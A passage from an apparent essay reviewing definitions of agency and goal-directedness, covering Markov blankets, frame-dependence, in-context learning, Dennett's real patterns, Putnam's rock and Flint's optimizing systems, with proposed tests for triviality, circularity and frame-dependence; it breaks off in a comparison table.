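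I think treating blankets as a modelling tool preserves the mathematics but removes their appeal for defining agency, because the modeller again chooses the boundary. A defender could insist that physics supplies the right variables, such as particle positions. Any blanket in those variables would then be a fact about the system, but there might not be one.

*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* questions the common assumption that Markov blankets arise naturally if the inside and outside have no direct connection. This can fail, for example, when a membrane takes a new random state, 0 or 1, every second, and both the inside and the outside copy the state it had a second earlier. The inside and outside always match, but the membrane's present state gives no information about either, so it is not a blanket. The membrane's whole history is a blanket, because once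 we know it, we know both the inside and the outside exactly, and neither adds any information about the other.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses a blanket's behaviour over time to define types of object. It accepts that such a definition is "environment-specific". For example, two thermostats set to 20 and 25 degrees behave identically in a house that never gets warmer than 15.

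Even a perfect method for finding blankets would only find boundaries. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) treats a cup's wall, rim and handle as its blanket, but says that the cup's blanket and its user's are different kinds of boundary. In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) speculatively proposes choosing the smallest boundary that makes a system most efficient at goal-directed work, but someone still has to specify the goal and the scale.

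### The thermostat, its designers and the time allowed

The thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test by itself but passes together with its designers. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent because training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the trained policy generally is not, because it doesn't change when its actions start to have different effects. They consider this an insight because it suggests that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

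Adding the designers changes both the boundary and the time scale. We can separate the two by keeping the boundary fixed and varying only the time allowed. *Adaptive Control Theory*, a 1960s encyclopaedia entry by Brian Gaines, describes an experiment in which a person and a simple servo each track a target. The servo is a device that moves to reduce its distance to the target. The experimenter reverses the sign of the input, so that an error to the left looks like an error to the right. The servo then makes every error worse and oscillates, while the person reverses her response in less than half a second. But for the first tenth of a second she may also push the wrong way, and an observer who stopped watching then would have no evidence that she can adapt.

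Waiting until behaviour has settled, as Kenton and colleagues do, solves this problem for the person but not for the thermostat, because nothing inside its casing will ever change the rule. A computer that trains a policy on Monday and runs it without further training on Tuesday is a harder case. Its casing is the same on both days, but it passes the test only on Monday. If engineers resume training every week, it also passes when we watch it for a year.

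### Learning with fixed weights

Kenton and colleagues' remark about frozen policies appeared in 2022. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, also stay fixed during a conversation, but what the model writes depends on everything in the conversation so far. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes such a policy as

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, C_t)$$

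where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s_t$ for the present situation, $a_t$ for the action and $C_t$ for a record of earlier situations, actions and rewards. The weights never change, but the record grows with every step, so the system can respond differently when the same situation comes up again.

This would count as agency under Kenton and colleagues' definition only if the system responds to the consequences of its actions. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that language models do learn from rewards in this way. It cites an experiment in which Laskin and colleagues trained networks on slot-machine problems. With their weights fixed, the networks improved at new problems in which the best arms were the opposite of those in training, so they could not have been repeating memorised answers. This test closely resembles moving the mouse's cheese, but these networks may not be a good guide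 to general-purpose language models.

How the improvement happens is less clear. *TR-ICRL* (2026) calls it a hypothesis that a fixed network implicitly carries out a reinforcement learning procedure each time it runs. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) studies models that attempt the same task repeatedly while keeping a transcript of every attempt, and counts any rule that maps transcripts to actions as a learning algorithm. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), however, considers the simplest set-up, a plain list of past attempts and their rewards, and concludes that the process is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning.

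The difference matters for agency because a model that imitates its earlier attempts may keep doing so after they are no longer rewarded. One could test this by reversing the rewards halfway through a conversation. A model that follows the rewards should change its behaviour, while one that copies its most frequent past action should not.

A system that changes its behaviour may still be following a very simple fixed rule. Suppose a program pulls one of two levers, repeating its last choice after a win and switching after a loss. Lever A wins 80% of the time and lever B wins 20%. The program leaves A after 20% of its pulls there and leaves B after 80%, so in the long run it chooses A 80% of the time. If we swap the odds, it soon chooses B 80% of the time. If both levers win equally often, whether 30% or 60% of the time, it divides its pulls evenly. Its choices therefore respond to the odds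 only when the choice of lever affects its chance of winning.

If the model includes the last pull and its result as variables, the program's policy is always "repeat after a win, switch after a loss", so it never adapts. If the model records only how often the program pulls each lever over a hundred rounds, the policy changes when the odds do, and the program passes Kenton and colleagues' test. They allow for this kind of description when they derive an agent's adaptation from its memory of earlier rounds.

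The claim that a frozen policy is not an agent therefore holds for policies that respond only to their present input, but not for every system with frozen weights. A language model that learns from its results can pass the test if we treat each message in a conversation as a round, but it fails if we treat each conversation as a round and it keeps no memory between conversations. Kenton and colleagues wrote that trained policies are not agents "in general", which leaves room for such exceptions, and their definition can handle them without amendment once someone has chosen the length of a round.

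### Adaptive with respect to what?

The disagreement over the lever-puller is partly about what counts as adaptation. Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh's *On the Definition of Adaptivity* (1963) as holding that "every system is adaptive with respect to" something, so the useful question is what a system is adaptive to. A thermostat is adaptive with respect to the weather, because it keeps a room near 20 degrees in many kinds of weather, but not with respect to the heater's wiring, because it stops doing so if someone rewires the heater.

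In his memoir, *Living in an Uncertain Universe*, Gaines recalls using Zadeh's paper in his theory of adaptive behaviour. His entry *Adaptive Control Theory* treats adaptation as a relation between a controller, the thing it controls and the controller's purpose. Since a designer or observer assigns the purpose, every controller is adaptive in some sense. The entry describes an adaptive controller as having an upper level that selects a policy and a lower level that carries it out. Even a simple servo fits this description if each available policy is to hold the output at one constant voltage, because the servo then "selects" a new policy whenever its voltage changes.

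Gaines also distinguishes stronger and weaker kinds of adaptation. A new shoe can adapt to any of several feet, but after adapting to one it may no longer be able to adapt to the others. He calls this potential adaptation, the weakest kind he thinks should count as adaptation. Compatible adaptation requires a system to remain able to adapt to every task in a set, whatever it has done before. A language model that begins each conversation without memories is like a new shoe each time. This doesn't settle whether it can adapt again when the rewards change during a long conversation.

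Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, formalise the idea that adaptation is relative. They use "agent" for any policy, so even a rock qualifies. We choose a set of policies, called a basis, and a learning rule that picks one of them after each history. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, for any policy in any environment, infinitely many bases don't contain the policy but can reproduce its behaviour by switching between their members.

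Suppose a rock could in principle stay or jump each second, and always stays. Take a basis of two policies: "stay on even seconds, jump on odd ones" and "jump on even seconds, stay on odd ones". Switching between them every second, so that the current policy always prescribes "stay", reproduces the rock's behavior exactly. Because this switching never stops, the rock meets Abel and colleagues' definition of a continual learner relative to this basis. If we add "always stay" to the basis, the rock follows that one policy from the start and is no longer a continual learner.

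The thermostat behaves similarly. If the basis consists of the policies "always on" and "always off", the thermostat keeps switching between them for as long as the room keeps crossing 20 degrees. If the basis has one policy for each possible dial setting, its policy was fixed at "on below 20, off otherwise" before anyone installed it.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* relies on this theorem to claim that whether a system adapts depends on the frame. The theorem shows that we can always describe a system as switching between policies, but the rock's switches depend only on the clock, not on its experience or on any benefit. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes the rock because the rock will stay where it is regardless of what jumping would achieve. Its verdicts depend on the boundary, the variables and the length of a round, but not on the choice of basis.

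Abel, Precup and colleagues answer the worry that depending on a basis makes their definition empty by saying that practical constraints usually suggest one. An engineer who builds a neural network of a certain size can take as the basis the set of policies that its possible weights produce, with gradient descent as the learning rule. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning, applies the definition this way. A system that stops updating its weights before deployment has ended its search, so it is not a continual learner.

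Using the possible weights as the basis works well for a network that responds only to its present input. For a language model, a basis of policies that ignore the earlier conversation is equally natural. The model settled on one set of weights when training ended, but it may switch between these policies every time it reads a new result.

Some comparisons between learners don't require a basis. Abel, Precup and colleagues tested two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, in a world that switched randomly among ten sets of rules. The chance of a switch was 0.1% at each step, and the learners could not observe switches directly. One learner kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, and the other gradually stopped. The learner that kept adjusting earned more reward on average over 250 runs. It never settles relative to a basis of policies that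 respond only to the present state. If we added its complete rule, including its memory, to that basis, it would count as having settled from the start, but it would still earn more reward than the other learner.

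## Is dependence on a frame a defect?

The program that repeats its choice of lever after a win and switches after a loss passes Kenton and colleagues' test if we treat a hundred pulls as one round, but fails if we treat each pull as a round. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this. They argue that an agent must meet four conditions, and that whether a system meets each one depends on a commitment the observer makes independently. These commitments are a boundary, a reference object (such as a set of causal variables) for identifying the source of an action, a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Together they form a "reference frame", so we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame.

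Abel and colleagues call this argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame, and a proof of their main claim, to later work. Neither that work nor a published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest work is Jørgensen and colleagues' account of when a coarse causal model is an abstraction of a finer one. They cite Abel and colleagues' paper, but they were studying when a group counts as a single agent.

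### From four conditions to one answer

Suppose there are two ways to make each of the four commitments, which gives 16 frames. If a thermostat meets each condition under one option and fails it under the other, and the options don't affect each other, it is an agent in exactly one of the 16. The argument works for this thermostat, and would work even if only one condition depended on the frame, as long as the thermostat met the other three. It doesn't work for a system that fails some condition under every option. If no choice of variables makes a rock the source of its own rolling, the rock is not an agent in any of the 16 frames.

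The paper's supporting claims are also narrower than its conclusion. Abel and colleagues claim that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, that nearly all judgements about goals depend on an arbitrary reference point, and that many systems adapt in one frame but not in another. About the source of action, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers in some cases. These claims support the view that many answers change with the frame, but the paper's main claim covers any measurement of any system. That claim is true of every system in the weaker sense that we have to make the four commitments before we can apply the conditions. Every sensible set of commitments might still lead us to classify a person as an agent and a rock as a non-agent.

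### Two frames with opposite answers

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call these commitments arbitrary. But two frames can give opposite answers without the choice between them being arbitrary, because one may be worse. For example, the model of the mouse on the ice that leaves out the cheese makes wrong predictions once the cheese moves, and the street lamp seems to adapt to the seasons only if the modeller has merged dark with dusk. In both cases there is a reason to reject one of the frames, regardless of which answer anyone prefers.

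The choice of frame would be arbitrary if there were never a reason to prefer one frame over another. But Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for selecting frames are defensible, and they suggest that the intentional stance could become one, by favouring the frame that predicts or explains most. If they are right, it is also unclear whether the choice is arbitrary.

Predictive success can't always determine which description to use. Both descriptions of the lever-puller are accurate, since one predicts each pull and the other predicts how often the program pulls each lever in the long run. An engineer should use the long round if she wants to know whether the program will take advantage of a change in the odds, and the short round if she wants to know whether its rule will ever change. Each purpose has a correct answer, but someone who asks only whether the program is an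 agent hasn't said which purpose they have in mind.

### If triviality can be repaired

The claim about goals relies on the result that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Abel and colleagues add that one could credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, or a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees with the goal of doing so. They infer that we need a further principle to identify the meaningful goals, and that this principle is part of the frame.

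A repair for triviality is a principle of this kind, so it can reduce the dependence but not remove it entirely. Suppose the thermostat's settings run from 15 to 25 in whole degrees, and we apply MacDermott and colleagues' measure to the broken thermostat, with a utility of 1 for 20 degrees and 0 for anything else. If we count all 11 settings as options, it produces the best one every time and gets the maximum score, $\ln 11$, or 2.40. If we count only the setting it can produce, it scores $\ln 1 = 0$. The score depends on the frame, but we have good reason to prefer the second, because no temperature reading would make this thermostat produce any of the other ten settings.

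Different repairs also give the same result in many cases. The measures proposed by MacDermott and colleagues and by Everitt and colleagues both give the maximum score to a mouse that always finds the cheese, and zero to one that goes either way at random. They give different scores to a mouse that always avoids the cheese, but we can resolve that difference by specifying whether "directed at cheese" includes reliably avoiding it.

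So a successful repair would weaken the claim that nearly all judgements about goals depend on an arbitrary choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would still support the claim that they depend on some choice, since even complete knowledge of a policy isn't enough to identify a system's goal without an assumption about how the system pursues it.

### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard defend a stronger thesis, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start from the intentional stance, on which we are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. Several attributions can then be equally valid, each in its own context. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a modelling framework fits a system. Treating the score as a property of the system assumes that the system has a hidden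 goal, which is an assumption the intentional stance was meant to avoid. They add that if we probe for intentional behaviour, we will of course find it.

The last remark is wrong about the measures they discuss, which often give a negative result. Orseau and colleagues' formula classifies the system that runs in circles as a device, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse in an empty grid a score of zero. A score can also describe a relation without being subjective. Whether a key opens a lock depends on both the key and the lock, and anyone can check it. Once someone has chosen the variables and a utility function, anyone can check how well they predict the mouse's behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result isn't a fact about the mouse alone.

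Their questions about what we are trying to measure are harder to answer. They ask whether a mouse wants cheese if it wants cheese tomorrow, or wants it only with olives, or doesn't know that it wants it. They also cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracks how far the animal is through a task. They interpret this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it, so a search for an inner representation of the goal may fail even in a system that reliably reaches it.

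*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* is more optimistic. It proposes intervening on systems to distinguish those that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal. The two views may be compatible, because a record of progress towards an end contains some information about that end.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying goal-directed behaviour as something that emerges when many systems interact. They would put AI systems into realistic simulations with other agents, vary the constraints and observe the behaviour, much as pilots learn in simulators because mistakes in the air are dangerous. Researchers could look for persistence, sensitivity to norms and causal intervention without deciding what any system wants. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a simulation may not resemble real use, and that people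 keep changing how they use AI systems.

This could be a good way to find dangerous behaviour, but it needs a frame too. Whoever builds the simulation decides which systems it contains, how long it runs and what counts as persistence, which a marble in a bowl also has. Rajcic and Søgaard say they can accept the existing measures as useful tools if researchers make the measures' assumptions prominent and use them only in suitable settings. This is close to MacDermott and colleagues' own view that a score is evidence relative to the chosen variables.

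*A Matter of Time* (2026), which develops a general theory of agency, raises a different worry about giving the observer such a large role. If a system is an agent whenever an observer can identify a state it prefers, we can no longer distinguish norms that the system generates from functions that a user imposes on it. Whoever turned the dial set the thermostat's target of 20 degrees, however we describe the thermostat. A frame-dependent theory can represent this difference, but only in a frame that includes the person who turned the dial.

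### A pattern in the dots

The main alternative to Rajcic and Søgaard's thesis is that a pattern may be visible only from a certain stance and still be real. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) defends this "mild realism" about beliefs. It falls between Jerry Fodor's view that the pattern of belief must be a pattern of structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that it exists only in the eyes of the beholders.

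He illustrates it with six pictures, each made of ten rows of 90 dots. The dots in each row alternate between ten black and ten white, which makes five black bars, but the printer has added a different amount of noise to most of the pictures. Transmitting a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are the wrong colour, we can send the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to locate any dot, so the list takes 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits. If half are wrong, there is no pattern left to exploit, and we might as well send all 900 bits.

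According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with that description. If we rewrote a noisy picture of bars as a string of letters and digits, nobody would see the bars, but the shorter description would still exist. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss.

Naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter would be cheating. Dennett points out that the names have to cover every possible picture of 900 dots, so each name is as long as the dot-by-dot list. Like one of these names, the utility function $U_\pi$ fits perfectly but is about as long as the policy it rewards.

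We can apply the same test to a mouse that makes 900 choices between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A list of its moves takes 900 bits. If we already know where the cheese was each time, we can use the description "towards the cheese, with one mistake in five" to shorten the list to about 650 bits. This saves 0.28 bits per choice, which equals the mouse's score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure once we convert that score, 0.193, from natural logarithms to bits. Their measure is therefore a version of the compression test that leaves out the length of the goal's description.

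This answers part of Rajcic and Søgaard's argument. Two successful descriptions of the mouse don't have to conflict, since the same data can contain several patterns. "It goes to the cheese" and "it goes to something yellow" may both be true.

The compression test is less useful for deciding which patterns amount to agency. The bars are a real pattern, but no one thinks the picture is an agent, and Newton's laws compress the path of a falling rock very well without making the rock an agent. We still need something like Orseau and colleagues' comparison, in which a goal-based description has to do better than a mechanical one. The philosopher Manolo Martínez and a co-author have made the idea of a real pattern more exact using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another. This measures how much a description helps, but we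 still have to decide how much help is enough.

An exact definition can also pick out something of no interest. Dennett's example is his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it is useless for making predictions. Similarly, a frame can give a definite answer about agency that is of no use.

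### What velocity has that agency lacks

A passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train that is moving at 30. Her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Nobody considers this a defect in the concept of velocity. If $v$ is her velocity relative to the track and $u$ is the train's, her velocity relative to the train is

$$v' = v - u$$

The same rule works for everyone on board and in both directions. It also leaves some quantities unchanged. At these speeds, observers on the train and beside the track agree on her acceleration and on how much faster she is walking than the passenger behind her.

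Physicists have a reason to treat the train and the track as equally good frames for velocity, because no mechanical experiment inside a smoothly moving train can show which of them is "really" moving. Anyone who claims that frames for agency are arbitrary needs a similar reason. Experiments with the mouse and the cheese suggest that there isn't one in general, because they favour some frames over others.

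Theories of agency also have no rule for converting an answer from one frame to another. Compare the lever-puller with a program that always pulls lever A. If each pull is a round, both programs fail Kenton and colleagues' test, because neither ever changes its rule. If a hundred pulls are a round, the lever-puller passes and the other program still fails. No rule could calculate the second answer from the first, because programs with the same answer in the first frame have different answers in the second. We could calculate the second answer from each program's full policy and the odds on the levers, but then we would just be applying the test again.

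Jørgensen and colleagues provide part of what is missing. Their abstractions relate whole models instead of answers, so we can see which agents each model contains. In their "strong" version, every change we could make to the coarse model must correspond to some change in the fine one. Unlike the rule for velocity, abstraction works only from the fine model to the coarse one, because many fine models can have the same coarse abstraction.

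Some quantities stay the same when the frame changes. Jiang showed that the expected reward of a given policy from the start of a game doesn't depend on where we draw the boundary between the player and the game. But expected reward measures success, and a system can succeed by luck or by design without pursuing anything. Nobody seems to have found a quantity that measures agency and is the same in every reasonable frame.

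### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed set of states according to fixed rules. John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. If they are right, a rock implements every such automaton, and anyone who thinks implementing the right one is enough to have a mind must accept that rocks have minds.

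Chalmers (1996) reconstructs Putnam's proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Let $s_1$ to $s_7$ be the ranges of states it passes through in each of the seven minutes. If we define the rock's state A as being in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and its state B as being in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$, then the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does.

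Chalmers replies that to implement the machine, the rock's states must change according to all the machine's rules, even in circumstances that didn't arise. Putnam's mapping reproduces only one run. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that is neither A nor B. The machine might also have a rule, unused in this run, that takes it from C to D, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

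But Chalmers shows that this requirement is easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, the clock's successive states stand for one run of the machine. When it is at 2, they stand for a run that starts from a state the first run missed. We add dial settings in this way until the runs cover every state of the machine. The object would then follow the machine's rules from any of these states. So anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input, and marks on a rock could serve as the dial. Chalmers concludes that we should consider automata with more internal structure, which an object must match part by part.

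Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, retreats to a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given machine running a given program on a given input. He thinks this is enough to show that computation cannot explain feelings or visual experiences. It does seem odd that what a person feels now could depend on events that never happen. Counterfactuals are less puzzling for agency, because to say that a mouse wants cheese is partly to say what it would do if the cheese were somewhere else.

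Chalmers's reply therefore applies only partly to agency. It works against a utility function that assigns 1 to a single recorded history, the counterpart of Putnam's mapping, because the thermostat and the timer would have behaved differently given other readings. But it doesn't work against $U_\pi$, which already covers every reading the system could receive. A rock would maximise its own $U_\pi$ whatever happened to it. Kenton and colleagues exclude the rock with a different counterfactual. They ask whether its policy would change if its actions had different effects.

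The other way to exclude these constructions is to restrict the mapping. In a forum post, Caio Petroncini observes that engineers read the bits in a processor by measuring voltages in particular places, using a rule they fixed before running any program. But to write down Putnam's mapping, one must already know what the machine does. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that a list of consecutive integers could "implement" any program in the same way, by letting each number stand for the corresponding step.

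Chalmers chose not to object that Putnam's states are unnatural, because he saw no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones. Millhouse (2021) offers a measurable substitute for that distinction, and it comes in degrees. On his account, a physical system instantiates a pattern better the shorter the program needed to translate the system's states into the pattern. The same measure applies to agency, where it counts against utility functions such as $U_\pi$.

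### Stating the frame

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) has a modeller state the frame in full before applying its definition of an agent. She specifies what counts as outside the system, which coarse labels she will use, two time horizons, and a policy for maintaining the system. To be an agent in that frame, the system must have states from which it can remain within safe limits, its labels must stay stable over one horizon, and its actions must be able to affect what is outside it over the other. The paper treats these choices as part of the description, and compares systems only when the choices match. We could not use the definition to rank a bacterium watched for a day against a thermostat watched for a minute.

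Stating the frame isn't enough, because someone could state that they are using $U_\pi$. The modeller should also have a reason for her frame other than the answer it gives, such as better predictions or a question she needs to answer. Anyone who applies the same frame to the same system should get the same result. Since there is no general rule for converting between frames, she should also say which changes to her frame would reverse the answer.

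"The thermostat adapts to the way its heater is wired if we include its designers and give them time to produce a new model, but not otherwise" meets these requirements. "The thermostat is an agent" doesn't, and two people could disagree about it while agreeing on everything the thermostat and its designers would do.

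## How can a proposed definition be tested for all three defects?

Stating the frame helps only if the definition is worth applying in some frame. There is a short test for each of the three defects, and none of the tests requires us to agree beforehand on what agency is.

### The procedures

Triviality is the easiest defect to test for:

1. Say which systems the definition should cover, such as all physical objects or all computer programs.
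2. Apply it to a rock, to a policy that picks its actions at random, and to a lookup table that lists an action for every history.
3. Name a system in the domain that the definition excludes, and point to the words that exclude it.

Only the last step is decisive, because admitting one of the systems in step 2 can be justified. For example, a lookup table copied from a chess player makes the same moves as the player, so a definition based only on behaviour has to treat the two alike.

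The test for circularity uses nonsense words:

1. Replace "agent" with "florp", and replace each word that might depend on it, such as "act", "perceive" or "goal", with another nonsense word.
2. Ask someone who has never seen the original whether a vending machine is a florp.
3. If she can't tell, explain the other nonsense words to her without using "florp" or any nonsense word that is still unexplained.
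4. Put the explanations into the definition and repeat the test for triviality.

The fourth step is necessary because an explanation broad enough to avoid the circle may also be broad enough to admit everything.

Frame-dependence takes more work:

1. Write down the variables, the boundary, the time scale and what counts as a goal or as adaptation, then classify a few systems.
2. Change one of these choices at a time. Split a variable or merge two, move a part across the boundary, and watch for a much longer or shorter time.
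3. Record which verdicts change. For each change, look for a reason to reject one of the two frames that doesn't depend on its verdict.

### Anything that perceives and acts

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on AI, counts as an agent anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its surroundings with sensors and acting on them with actuators. A rock that "perceives" pushes and "acts" by rolling meets this definition. So does a random policy, and a footnote in the chapter explains how to estimate the probability of each of its actions by trying each sequence of inputs many times. The lookup table also meets the definition, because the chapter describes an agent's behaviour as a table from inputs to actions.

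The definition excludes the number seven, and perhaps a particle that never interacts with anything, but it is hard to name an ordinary physical object that fails to meet it. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, similarly concluded that every program is an agent if its environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output.

If we replace "agent", "perceiving" and "acting" with nonsense words, the definition becomes "a florp is anything that we can view as blicking its surroundings with sensors and dakking on them with actuators." Nobody could use this to classify a vending machine, and defining a sensor as what a florp blicks with doesn't help. Treating the two verbs as receiving input and producing output removes the circularity, but then the rock counts as an agent.

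The textbook definition gives the same result in every frame because it classifies everything the same way. Its results seem to depend on the frame, since a calculator that nobody touches for an hour perceives nothing in that hour. Franklin and Graesser similarly say that a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in an environment without light. But they read "can be viewed as" to mean that the system must be an agent in some environment, so the robot meets the definition even in a dark room, as long as a lit one is possible.

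Russell and Norvig would accept most of this. They call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. They say one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after someone enters 2 + 2, but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

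Franklin and Graesser wanted to separate agents from other programs. Their definition requires a system to sense its environment and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and to affect what it senses later. The definition is not trivial, because it excludes a payroll program, which stops after each run and whose output doesn't normally affect its later input. But a bacterium and a thermostat both pass, and Franklin and Graesser say that the class is too large to be useful without further conditions.

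The nonsense test reveals a circle in the word "agenda". An agenda is explained as something that may consist of evolved drives or of goals designed in by "some other agent", so when "florp" replaces "agent", it appears again in the explanation. This circle is harmless if every chain of designers ends in an animal with evolved drives, because those drives serve as the base case.

Changing the time scale causes more difficulty for Franklin and Graesser's definition. If a payroll program underpays people, some will eventually resign, and the next month's input will be a shorter list of staff. Over a year, the program runs every month and its output affects what it senses, so only the requirement that an agent have an agenda still excludes it. The number of agents also depends on how finely we divide a system. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that maintains a file system, both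 as a single agent and as four agents, with one each for wandering, compressing files, making backups and putting Sumpy to sleep.

### A small target and a wide basin

*The Ground of Optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. Builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint qualify, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders will replace it the next day. Flint doesn't equate optimizing systems with agents, since a tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. However, Kenton and colleagues list the definition among existing ways to characterise agents, so it is worth testing as a definition of agency.

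The definition is not trivial, because some systems fail it. Rolling billiard balls fail because moving one of them will probably change where they all come to rest, so there is no target set that they still reach after the disturbance. A rock on a beach also fails, because it stays a rock without moving towards a smaller set of configurations. The random policy passes or fails depending on its surroundings. A mouse that wanders at random over an open field doesn't tend to end up anywhere in particular, but in a closed maze with one inescapable pit it ends up in the pit from every starting point. A lookup table that controls a robot passes wherever the policy it lists would pass.

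The disturbances also prevent us from choosing the target afterwards. *Defining optimization*, a research group's account of the problem, says that one could call the exact outcome of any process its target, and that a good definition should clarify this. Under Flint's definition, the exact resting place of the billiard balls is not a target because a small push would have changed it. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley still counts as a weak optimizing system. *Defining optimization* accepts such cases and says that agents are a more interesting class of optimizers.

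The definition also passes the nonsense test. "A florping system tends to move towards a small set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, despite disturbances" contains no unexplained word except the one we are defining, so someone who has never heard of optimization could use it to classify the billiard table.

She would still have to find the basin, and this is easy to get wrong. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate $x$:

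$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.004\,x\,(x^2 - 2)$$

Flint says that the program can start from any number and will recover if someone overwrites the estimate while it runs. This is true for values between 0 and about 15.8, but from −1 the program converges to $-\sqrt{2}$, and from 100 it jumps to about −3,899 and then keeps moving further away. The program is still an optimizing system, but its basin is much smaller than Flint claims.

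### Changing Flint's frame

The choice of variables can change whether the ball meets the definition. Flint says that the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. It tends towards maximum entropy, but nearly all its possible configurations are already at or near the maximum, so the target set is not small.

The same argument applies to a ball in a sealed valley if we describe every particle. When a 1 kg ball comes to rest a metre lower, 9.8 joules become heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this multiplies the number of possible states of the particles by about

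$$e^{E/k_BT} = e^{9.8/(1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300)} \approx e^{2.4 \times 10^{21}}$$

where $E$ is the heat, $T$ the temperature and $k_B$ Boltzmann's constant. Almost every state in the basin therefore already has the ball at the bottom. If we record only the ball's position, the target is one point in a wide valley and the ball passes. If we record every particle, the target is nearly the whole basin and the ball fails. Letting the heat escape would solve the problem, but Flint requires a closed system. Flint also describes a computer by the configuration of its atoms, which favours the kind of description under which the ball fails.

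Requiring a closed system settles some disputes about the boundary. Bricks turn into a house only when the system includes builders, and Flint includes them in order to study whole systems rather than the inert part that something else is optimizing.

Whether a satellite counts as an optimizing system depends on the time scale. Flint excludes satellites because a push changes a satellite's orbit and the satellite doesn't tend to return. But over decades, drag from the upper atmosphere brings satellites down from a wide range of low orbits, even after a moderate push, so "wreckage on the ground" can serve as a target set. Over a long enough time, every system fails the definition. Flint notes that anything in a sealed chamber will eventually decay into a uniform gas, and suggests either supplying power from outside or saying that a system optimizes up to some time $T$. The second option makes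 the time scale part of the definition.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Some definitions count a thing as an optimiser if some quantity is much higher than it would be without that thing. Filan objects in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* that a bottle cap would then count as optimising for keeping water in the bottle, although it is just a rigid object that someone designed for this purpose. He credits the example to Abram Demski.

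Flint's definition correctly excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If we enlarged the basin to include water outside the bottle, the system would still not meet the definition, because an ordinary cap doesn't bring that water back.

Filan's other example is his liver. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, yet it seems wrong to say that his liver optimizes his bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, but that we can't expect to identify one part as the optimizer. Asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

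Kenton and colleagues object that Flint leaves open which part is the agent and which is its environment. Flint's partial answer is that a tiny change to some systems gives them a new target. A few altered memory cells could make a robot take a vase to a different place, whereas no tiny change makes a ball roll somewhere else. But Kenton and colleagues point out that changing almost any variable in a causal model will affect the outcome. If the robot takes the vase to whichever table has a red label, moving the label also redirects the robot, even though no one thinks the label is the agent.

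| Test | Textbook definition | Flint's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rock on a beach | Passes | Fails |
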